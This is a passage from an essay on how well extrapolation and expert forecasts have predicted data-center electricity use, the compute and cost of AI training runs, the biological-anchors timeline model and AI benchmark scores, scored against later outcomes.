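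This scoring also favors bottom-up models, because the "later estimates" mostly come from bottom-up models too. Ireland is one of the few countries that meter data centers separately, and their measured use there rose from 1.2 TWh in 2015 to 3.0 TWh in 2020. This growth is consistent with a nearly flat world total, since Ireland attracts an unusual number of large data centers, but it shows that a global average can be misleading for a local grid.

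### The end of the plateau

Data centers' share of US electricity use rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives the 2023 total as 176 TWh. Extending the slow growth in the 2016 Berkeley forecast to 2023 gives about 75 TWh, 1.2 doublings too low.

A cruder extrapolation would have done better for 2023. The Berkeley study's estimates imply that US consumption grew from about 29 TWh in 2000 to 70 TWh in 2014. Continuing at the same average percentage rate gives about 123 TWh in 2023, which is too low by a factor of only about 1.4, though the same method gives too high a figure for 2020. But that rate averages a period of rapid growth with one of little growth, and a forecaster in 2016 would have had little reason to prefer it to the recent trend, which was consistent with known improvements in efficiency.

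AI was a large part of the change, as companies bought many specialized chips to train and run their models. But the number of ordinary servers grew too. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Berkeley laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that the number of servers in US data centers rose from 16.3 million in 2018 to 30.9 million in 2024, of which only 4.2 million had AI chips. AI servers use far more power each, and one with eight GPUs will average more than 4 kilowatts in 2026, about 18 times as much as the server in the invented example. Savings on cooling had also slowed, and the average US PUE fell only from 1.55 in 2018 to 1.45 in 2024.

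Neither trend extrapolation nor bottom-up modeling predicted the growth in electricity demand from AI. Masanet and colleagues named AI as a technology that could increase demand, but they projected that data centers' worldwide electricity use would rise only 2% from 2018 to 2023. Masanet did tell UC Santa Barbara that projections for information technology would not be accurate beyond a few years. A bottom-up model can calculate the effect of new servers very well once somebody knows how many of them people will buy, but in 2020 nobody knew this for AI servers.

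Andrae and Edler came closer to predicting the faster growth of the 2020s. They assumed that electricity use would rise steeply because efficiency gains would drop to 5% a year from 2022 as Moore's law slowed. Their best case has it growing by about 13% a year from 2020 to 2030, close to the IEA's figure of 12% for the years to 2024. Its 1,137 TWh for 2030 is also not far above the 945 TWh that the IEA projected in 2025. But the best case overestimated use in 2020, and they expected the rise to come from data traffic and slowing efficiency gains. According to Smith and colleagues, chips have kept becoming more efficient while demand has grown even faster. The forecast would also have been hard to act on, because it had been wrong for years and its three cases for 2030 ranged from 1,137 to 7,993 TWh.

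### Forecasts for 2030

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. This was at the low end of the range the laboratory published in December 2024, partly because companies had received fewer GPUs than analysts first reported. Smith and colleagues estimate growth of 22% in 2025 and project use of 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh.

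The IEA found that data centers' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*, which would bring the world total to roughly 485 TWh. The IEA puts data centers' share of US power demand in 2025 at about 7%, whereas the Berkeley figures imply less than 6%, so experts still disagree about how much electricity data centers use now.

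Their forecasts differ by more. In early 2025 the IEA projected that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030, using a method much like Berkeley's. The newer Berkeley projection is 50% higher, which Smith and colleagues attribute to different assumptions about sales of servers and AI chips. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, has also raised its forecasts. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, a range 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios.

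Bottom-up models remain weakest at predicting sales. Chip buyers place orders six months to two years ahead, and forecasts beyond that are uncertain. Smith and colleagues compared successive editions of the market data they buy. Newer editions cut the number of AI chips expected to ship in 2030 by as much as half, but revenue forecasts rose because each chip was expected to be larger and more expensive. Raising the assumed utilization and idle power of AI servers that answer users' requests also adds about 20% to the forecast of electricity use in 2030, and few measurements exist to show which assumptions are right.

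A simple extrapolation at 22% a year from 2024 gives 633 TWh in 2030, within 3% of the detailed model's central figure. Using the previous year's growth of 14% instead gives only 421 TWh. Utilities also have information from the applications that developers file to connect new data centers to the grid. Koomey's 2026 report warns that some of these may be inflated or duplicates, so adding them up could repeat the overestimates of 1999 and 2007.

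## Computing power used to train AI models

Training an AI model means running it on a huge number of examples and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the results. The number of operations (FLOP) this takes roughly measures how much hardware the developer used and for how long. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. At that rate, it grows more than tenfold each year, whereas doubling every two years would take almost seven years to produce the same growth.

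### The 3.4-month trend

Amodei and Hernandez picked results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of computation for their time and came with enough detail to estimate it. The series runs from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that made deep learning popular, to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Where they could, they counted the operations in one pass through the model and multiplied by the number of passes. Otherwise they multiplied the number of GPUs by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that peak they assumed the chips had achieved, usually a third. For AlexNet, the two methods give 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is small compared with the 300,000-fold rise over the series.

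The choice of models mattered more. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) put the trend line at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in May 2020. Extending it back to October 2017 gives a figure about 50 times lower than the 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP that AlphaGo Zero used, so AlphaGo Zero, the endpoint of the 300,000-fold figure, was an outlier. The trend was also based on only five years of data. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, error in the estimated growth rate accounts for about 60% of the variance in an eight-year forecast from such a short record.

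OpenAI thought the trend might last several more years but warned that past data could not show how long. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, made a firmer forecast in 2018, telling a congressional hearing that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years using only proven hardware technologies.

Eight more years of doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied training compute by about 300 million. Growth of four to five times a year, which is close to what researchers have measured since, would multiply it by 65,000 to 390,000 over the same period.

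The record for training computation rose little at first. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, one doubling more than AlphaGo Zero, when the trend implied nine. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run it lists is for Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares four forecasts with that figure.

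| Forecast for July 2025 | FLOP | Log error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero | 3 × 10³¹ | +16 |
| Lohn and Musser's trend line, extended | 5 × 10²⁹ | +10 |
| Doubling every two years from AlphaGo Zero | 2 × 10²⁴ | −8 |
| No change from AlphaGo Zero | 1.6 × 10²³ | −12 |

The best of these forecasts used the slow trend that OpenAI had found for 1959 to 2012 and thought had ended. Forecasting no change worked about as well as extending the 3.4-month doubling trend, even though computation rose 3,000-fold.

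OpenAI's original estimate of more than tenfold growth a year was probably too high from the start, which would explain the apparent structural break. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), which covers many more models, finds that computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, a period that includes the years OpenAI measured.

### How long could anyone afford it?

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when the trend would become unaffordable. The calculation is

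years left = years for the cost to rise tenfold × log₁₀(spending limit ÷ present cost).

The computation used in the largest experiments was rising tenfold about every year, while the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey combined the two rates incorrectly. The correct figures are 1.05 to 1.3 years, which changes the dates below by at most about six months.) AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. Carey set the spending limit at $20 billion for a company, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and at $200 billion for the US government, or 1% of GDP. If specialized chips made computation a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another three or four years, up to ten in total.

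Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise with the prices Google charged for renting AI chips. The table combines the two sets of dates.

| Cost of the largest run | Comparison | Date on the trend | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450 million | | End of 2021 | Lohn and Musser |
| $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | October 2022 | Lohn and Musser |
| $20 billion | A large technology company's research budget | 2022 to early 2023 | Carey |
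| $200 billion | 1% of US GDP | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 | Carey |
| Over $20 trillion | All of US GDP | June 2026 | Lohn and Musser |

Even if the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser also considered the supply of chips. If the trend continued, by December 2025 a single training run would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. An error of a factor of ten in their chip count would move that date by only a year.

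Actual costs were far below these figures. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and about $50 million for its successor, GPT-4, in 2022. The GPT-4 figure is a seventieth of Lohn and Musser's figure for October 2022 and a four-hundredth of Carey's company limit. According to leaked data in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-4 trained on about 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at a third of peak speed, the training took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much computation on better chips, so it probably cost very roughly $500 million.

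So the trend had failed well before anyone ran out of money. Carey's limits were explicitly upper bounds, so they gave only the latest date by which growth must slow, not the new growth rate. Lohn and Musser correctly expected growth to slow rather than stop, and suspected that this had already begun. But they also expected progress to depend much less on larger training runs, and the runs have kept growing fivefold a year.

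Spending limits have risen. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At a yearly rate, that is about twice Carey's limit for a company, although it covers all of Anthropic's computing rather than a single experiment. Doubling the limit would have kept the 3.4-month trend affordable for only four or five more months.

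### The present pace

The current trend has the same problem in a milder form. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year and that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. The product of these two rates is almost exactly the measured fivefold growth in computation. At 3.5-fold a year, costs rise tenfold every 1.8 years. By Carey's formula, a cost of $500 million in 2025 would reach 1% of US GDP (now about $300 billion) in roughly 2030.

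Chip supply may limit the growth of training runs sooner. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year while new chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's size relative to that capacity doubles every year.

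The leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the world's chip supply has grown by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI points out that this can't continue once they have most of the supply. The whole industry would then have to build faster, and its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. In 2018, OpenAI put the world's entire hardware budget at $1 trillion and described such limits as far away.

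A single company's models can be a misleading guide to the trend. GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less computation in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) than GPT-4.5, released that February. According to Transformer, continuing the earlier pattern of GPT models would have required a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Training smaller models to reason step by step offered similar gains with much less computation. Someone tracking only OpenAI's main models would have concluded that growth had ended. But in November 2026, *Trends in AI* still estimated growth at fivefold a year, based on the five largest models at any time.

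### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made the best-known mechanistic forecast based on these trends. She estimated when developers would be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Nobody knew how much computation this would take with the methods of 2020, so Cotra first estimated it using several comparisons with biology, or "anchors". One was the computation a human brain does from birth to adulthood, and another was all the computation that nervous systems did during evolution. For other anchors, Cotra assumed a neural network about as powerful as the brain and estimated how much training it would need, which depends on whether it can learn from tasks lasting seconds or needs ones lasting years. Cotra then weighted the anchors and combined them into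 one probability distribution that spanned many orders of magnitude.

The second part of the model projected what developers could afford:

effective computation = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × improvement in algorithms since 2020.

The last factor accounts for better methods, which let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. For each year, the probability that enough computation is available is the share of the distribution below the affordable amount. Hadshar reports probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100 in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra's own median date was 2050.

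Each factor in the second part can be scored separately.

| Input | Cotra's forecast in 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run by 2025 | $1 billion | Very roughly $500 million |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁸, from the best chip prices |
| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective computation | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

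The spending forecast was good: it was about twice the actual figure after five years in which costs rose a hundredfold. Cotra was less accurate about the intervening years, expecting a training run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing $80 million by the end of 2021, though unreleased models might have cost that much. Cotra's model assumed that spending would double only every two years or so after 2025, and there is no sign yet of such a slowdown.

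The accuracy of the hardware forecast depends on which price is used. In a 2022 update, Cotra raised the forecast almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The whole change came from newer chips that were two to three times as powerful as the one used in the report, large companies paying a third to a half of the rental price, and developers using half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. The update is close to the figure in the table, which Hadshar extrapolated from Epoch AI's 2023 estimate. But GPT-4's estimated cost implies only about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the same as the original forecast for 2025. By that measure, the original forecast was only somewhat too pessimistic, and the update was too optimistic.

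Cotra's largest error was in estimating algorithmic progress. The estimate relied mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimize directly for something nobody has built. Cotra wrote that this input had received less time than any other main part of the model. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while efficiency improves much faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do.

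Effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with a forecast of 3.6-fold. After five years, that gap makes effective computation 230 times greater than forecast. The error in forecasting algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The measured rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, and one estimate for image recognition had an 80% range from about 2.2-fold to 5.6-fold a year.

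According to Alexander, Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which included AI speeding up its own development, gave a median date of 2043. In 2025 John Crox corrected its inputs using Epoch AI's measurements and got 2030. Alexander concludes that the model's structure was sound and that one poorly researched input spoiled the result. The critic who writes as Nostalgebraist had said early on that the elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, such as the one for algorithmic progress.

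This defense assumes that the anchors were about right, which nobody can check yet. In a comment on Hadshar's article, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called the distribution of required computation the most important and most subjective input. When he changed only this input, to a distribution he considered reasonable, the median was about 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* likewise objects that estimating the required computation was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. A corrected model that gives 2030 agrees with many current forecasts, but that does not show it is right.

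The headline dates therefore can't be fully scored. Cotra moved the median to 2040 in the 2022 update. The original model gave transformative AI about a one in twelve chance of arriving by 2030, so its arrival by then would count against the model but not quite refute it.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters (people selected for exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments) answered questions about training costs and algorithms. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compared their answers with the inputs to a model that extrapolated past trends, released by Epoch AI in May 2023.

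| Forecast | Cost of the largest run | Yearly growth in spending |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $35 million in 2024 | 6–11% |
| Experts | $60 million in 2024 | 6–20% |
| Epoch AI's model | $60 million in 2023 | 34–91% |
| Later estimates | $50 million in 2022 | About 250% since 2020 |

Spending grew faster than the top of Epoch AI's range. The simplest extrapolation would have come closest, since the research behind that range found that training costs for machine-learning systems in general roughly tripled every year from 2009 to 2022. Spending rose tenfold in the three years between GPT-4 and Grok 4, which is less than 250% a year but still more than 100%.

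The tournament's growth rates are averages for 2024 to 2050, so a few fast years don't strictly contradict them. The dollar amounts are harder to defend, because the superforecasters' median implies that the most expensive training run in 2050 will cost about $300 million, and Grok 4's probably cost more than that in 2025. GPT-4's training run had already cost more than their figure for 2024 before the tournament closed in October 2022, though its cost was not yet public.

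The forecasters' reasons help explain the miss. Most of the lower forecasts started from the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier. One team noted that training costs had been stuck at about $10 million for several years, which matches the public record after AlphaGo Zero. Others expected a shortage of training text or pointed to cost-cutting at technology companies. According to Hadshar's notes to the comparison, one team cited Carey's calculation that the trend would reach $200 billion by 2023 or 2024. That calculation ruled out tenfold growth every year, but it was no reason to expect growth of only 10% a year, which would have been affordable for many decades.

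The superforecasters expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition every 1.6 years. That was faster than Cotra's forecast but only about half the rate later measured, in halvings per year. The comparison is rough because the question was about a narrower task.

These inputs strongly affect the longer forecasts. Replacing Cotra's inputs for hardware, spending and algorithms with the superforecasters' medians, while keeping her model's anchors, moves the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090. In early 2023, Hadshar judged Cotra's inputs for hardware and spending more plausible than the superforecasters'. Hadshar also guessed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $650 million, halfway between Cotra's central and conservative figures. That guess was within a factor of about 1.4 of the rough cost estimate for Grok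 4.

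## Scores on AI benchmarks

Researchers measure the performance of AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Benchmarks allow some of the fairest comparisons between human forecasts and fitted curves, because several groups have registered forecasts of the same scores in advance. But the scores are hard to extrapolate. A new benchmark has almost no history, and by the time it has some, it may be near saturation, with scores too close to the maximum to distinguish between systems.

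### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. For each of four benchmarks, professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would achieve by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and shared a $5,000 prize pool. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems with free-form answers, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The last row of the table comes from a second round in 2022.

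| Forecast made | Benchmark | Due | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2021 | MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| 2021 | MATH | June 2025 | 52% | Passed by June 2023, with 69.6% |
| July 2022 | MMLU | June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |

In 2021, when the record on MATH was 6.9%, the forecasters expected it to almost double within a year and to rise more than sevenfold by 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years ahead of the forecast.

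The 2022 outcomes for both MATH and MMLU were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions, partly because Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH without that limit. A score of 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their distribution for 2026. The forecasts for the other two benchmarks were better. Progress was slightly faster than expected in recognizing actions in videos and somewhat slower in classifying images altered to fool the system.

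Someone extrapolating in 2021 would have had very little to work with. MATH was only a few months old, and the known results came from models that could barely do the problems. At least the ceiling was known, which makes it possible to turn a logistic curve into a straight line by plotting

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (100% − score))

against time. But the slope of that line was anyone's guess. The forecasters' medians for 2022 and 2025 do fit a single line, since a curve from 6.9% in August 2021 to 52% in June 2025 passes through 12% in June 2022. They had in effect drawn a smooth S-curve with a guessed slope. It implied a rise of 0.7 in the log-odds in the first year, and the actual rise was 2.6.

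Waiting a year for a second data point would not have helped. A line through the scores of 6.9% in August 2021 and 50.3% in June 2022 reaches 95% in June 2023. The best eligible score by then was 69.6%, so the extrapolation was 26 points too high, while a forecast of no change from June 2022 was 19 points too low.

The most useful evidence in 2021 probably came from other benchmarks. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. A forecaster can't estimate how likely such a jump is from one case, but it is a good reason to keep the forecast distribution wide.

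The outcome also depended heavily on timing, because Google published Minerva's score on the day the first forecasts fell due. Had it waited one more day, the record would still have been about 7%, and the no-change forecast would have beaten the contest's median. Benchmark records move in steps, like the hardware Sood and colleagues studied, and the date of a step can depend on when a company decides to publish. Under the contest's rules, which Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* repeats, a model did not have to be public, but its score had to appear in a paper or an official announcement. One participant in the 2022 round skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score, which OpenAI published the following March.

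In that second round, Hypermind's forecasters did better on MATH, where the outcome fell within their range, but their MMLU forecast was again far too low. Steinhardt had said at the time that it was too low, because combining the methods behind two existing models should already have given about 74%, more than the forecasters expected for the following June. He registered his own forecasts in July 2022, and the outcomes fell at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well.

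Steinhardt published his reasoning, which included a small mechanistic model for MATH. He listed improvements that researchers could make, such as larger models and better prompts, and thought that together they could easily add 14 points. The actual gain was 19 points. Most of the listed improvements contributed roughly as much as he had guessed, but he had forgotten that the next models would also train on more data. His final forecast was slightly too high, so the other evidence he considered, including the overall trend, must have more than offset the model's underestimate. A list of causes tends to give too low a total because it includes only the improvements somebody has thought of.

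### Scores too low, computing power too high

Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines where each of those outcomes fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. The forecasts showed no bias overall because errors in opposite directions canceled. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

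Underestimating benchmark scores while overestimating computing power is odd, since more computing power is a main reason scores rise. The choice of questions partly explains this. Several computing questions were about the TOP500 list of supercomputers, whose growth had slowed years earlier, rather than the computation used to train AI models. The counts of papers covered periods of about six months, over which conference deadlines can affect the totals more than growth does.

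The crowd's forecasts were inaccurate overall. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which zero is no better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible range. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of its forecasts scored below zero. Forecasts with longer horizons did no worse than those with shorter ones, and having more forecasters did not help. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome usually fell below its 10th percentile. The scores were low partly because many questions closed more than a year before the answer was known.

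Metaculus reviewed a broader set of 152 resolved AI questions and found that the crowd clearly beat naive baselines, but these baselines were no better than chance. Neither review compared the crowd with a fitted trend, so neither shows whether the forecasters' judgment added anything to extrapolation.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did include that comparison. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts make forecasts and try to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons.

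The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the participants' accuracy with that of two simple rules, one forecasting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

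These results may be weak evidence about AI. The institute attributes the success of the simple rules partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and the questions about AI benchmarks fit neither description. The institute's summary compares people with the two rules only across all 38 questions, but for four AI questions it gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

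| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On MATH at least, the experts beat the no-change rule. When they made their forecasts, the record was 50.3%. Their median forecast for 2024 was 80%, and the actual score was higher. The no-change rule would also have been wrong about the Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

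The superforecasters' predictions for MATH were too low, at first because their information was out of date. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. Steinhardt concluded that they had not anticipated Minerva's result and had perhaps run out of time to allow for it. The experts may have done better simply because they learned of it in time. Superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second stage, after the groups had exchanged evidence, but not by enough. A naive rule that started from the latest record would have avoided the initial error of using old information.

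The four outcomes are limited evidence that experts understand AI better than generalists do, because they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. Experts in climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. Specialists may simply tend to be optimistic about their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field advances quickly.

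### Fitting S-curves to scores

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six statistical methods for forecasting benchmark scores. The two simplest fit an S-curve that predicts scores directly from either a model's release date or the computation used to train it. The other four first fit a straight line that predicts a model's general ability from its release date or training computation, then fit an S-curve that predicts the benchmark score from that ability.

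Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures of ability. One was an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The other was the first principal component of scores on several benchmarks, which is a weighted average with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. An earlier study had found that this component accounts for about 80% of the variation in scores.

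To illustrate the two steps, suppose that the best models gain 150 Elo points a year, and that each 100 points adds 1 to the log-odds of a score on some benchmark. If the best score so far is 30%, a log-odds of −0.85, then a year later the log-odds should be 0.65 and the best score 66%. The forecaster needs very little history on the benchmark, because the rate of progress comes from the Elo ratings and the S-curve can be fitted to the scores of weak models as well as strong ones.

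To test the methods, the researchers took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks and sorted them into four groups by release date. To forecast each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups. They counted errors only for models that set a record, since records are what people usually want to forecast. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points.

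| Starting from | Directly to the score | By way of Elo | By way of the combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The best method started from the release date. Among leading models, a later date usually means both more computation and better training methods. Training computation does not reflect the better methods, and the computation figures also left out the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. As with Moore's law and Wright's, time can stand in for the causes of progress as long as those causes grow steadily. If developers suddenly stopped increasing computation, a forecast based on dates would continue to rise.

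Release date predicts scores well only for the leading models, because companies constantly release small, cheap models that are worse than the best models of the year before. In a separate test that included ordinary models, predictions from release date had a typical error of 14.6 points, compared with 10.2 for predictions from computation. Elo ratings (8.0) and the combined score (6.8) gave smaller errors, but a forecaster doesn't know a future model's Elo rating.

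The ranking of the six methods is not very secure, because few models set records and some test periods lasted only two months. Computation predicted scores slightly better than date did when each was used directly. The error of 19.7 for computation and Elo together looks more like noise than a fact about AI. Pimpale and colleagues did not score a no-change forecast, which can do well over two months.

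A combined score can also link benchmarks of different difficulty, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, showed. Each benchmark is useful for only a year or two, but an easy one overlaps in time with a harder one, and the models that took both connect them. Ho and colleagues assumed that

log-odds of the score = a × (C − D),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a depends on how much the difficulty of its tasks varies. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is 2, a model one unit better scores 88%. They estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

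The formula contains no dates, but the ability of the best models rose in nearly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. This provides a longer history than any single benchmark can. To test the trend, the researchers extended it using only data from before September 2024, and the resulting forecast was slightly too low for the following year. They deliberately chose a hard case, because OpenAI was about to release the first widely used reasoning model, which works through a problem in many steps before answering. Every later record in the data came from a model of this kind.

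The trend in AI benchmark scores may contain a structural break. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line whose slope could change once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with the yearly gain rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units. That is several months too early for reasoning models to be the cause, so either the estimate is imprecise or something else had already sped up progress. In simulated data with no acceleration, the same procedure falsely detected one 38% of the time.

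When almost every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the method tends to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. Its forecast for that benchmark will then be too low, even if its trend line for general ability is right. This problem would have mattered for MATH in 2021.

### People and a statistical model on the same scores

From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the record scores on several benchmarks at the end of 2025. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for January 2026 based on release dates and Elo ratings. Three benchmarks appeared in both sets of forecasts. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from Python software projects. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems, scored so that 0 matches the performance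 of the code provided and 1 matches that of a human expert's solution.

| Benchmark | Record given to respondents | Statistical forecast | Median of survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The survey had 421 respondents, though not all answered every question. They were not a typical group of experts. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results, describes them as mostly junior people in AI who expected rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

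On the first two benchmarks, the people and the model were about equally accurate. The model's errors were 6 and 16 percentage points, and the median respondent's were 7 and 20. Both forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench. A forecast of no change would have been far worse, with errors of 26 and 47 points.

The people clearly won on RE-Bench mostly because the two groups were forecasting different things. An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it run programs and edit files, and carefully tuning that software can raise the agent's score a great deal. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple agent, while the best public agent using that model scored 62%. They assumed such tuning in the forecasts shown in the table for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and without it they forecast only 54%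 and 55%. For RE-Bench they had only METR's results, from agents with little tuning, so they made no forecast for well-tuned agents and warned that 0.73 might be too low.

The RE-Bench outcome is also less certain than the others, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and some stronger models were untested. The statistical forecast's central date for a score of 1 was December 2026, with a very wide 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date was about a year earlier than the central one but within the interval.

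Wrong starting points account for some of the survey's errors. AI Digest told respondents that the record on Cybench was 35%, but it acknowledges in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Adding the difference between these scores to the median forecast, on the log-odds scale, would have raised it from 62% to about 71% and halved the error. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started too high. They reasoned from the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for its o3 model during the survey, but AI Digest excluded that score because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each task and the question permitted only one.

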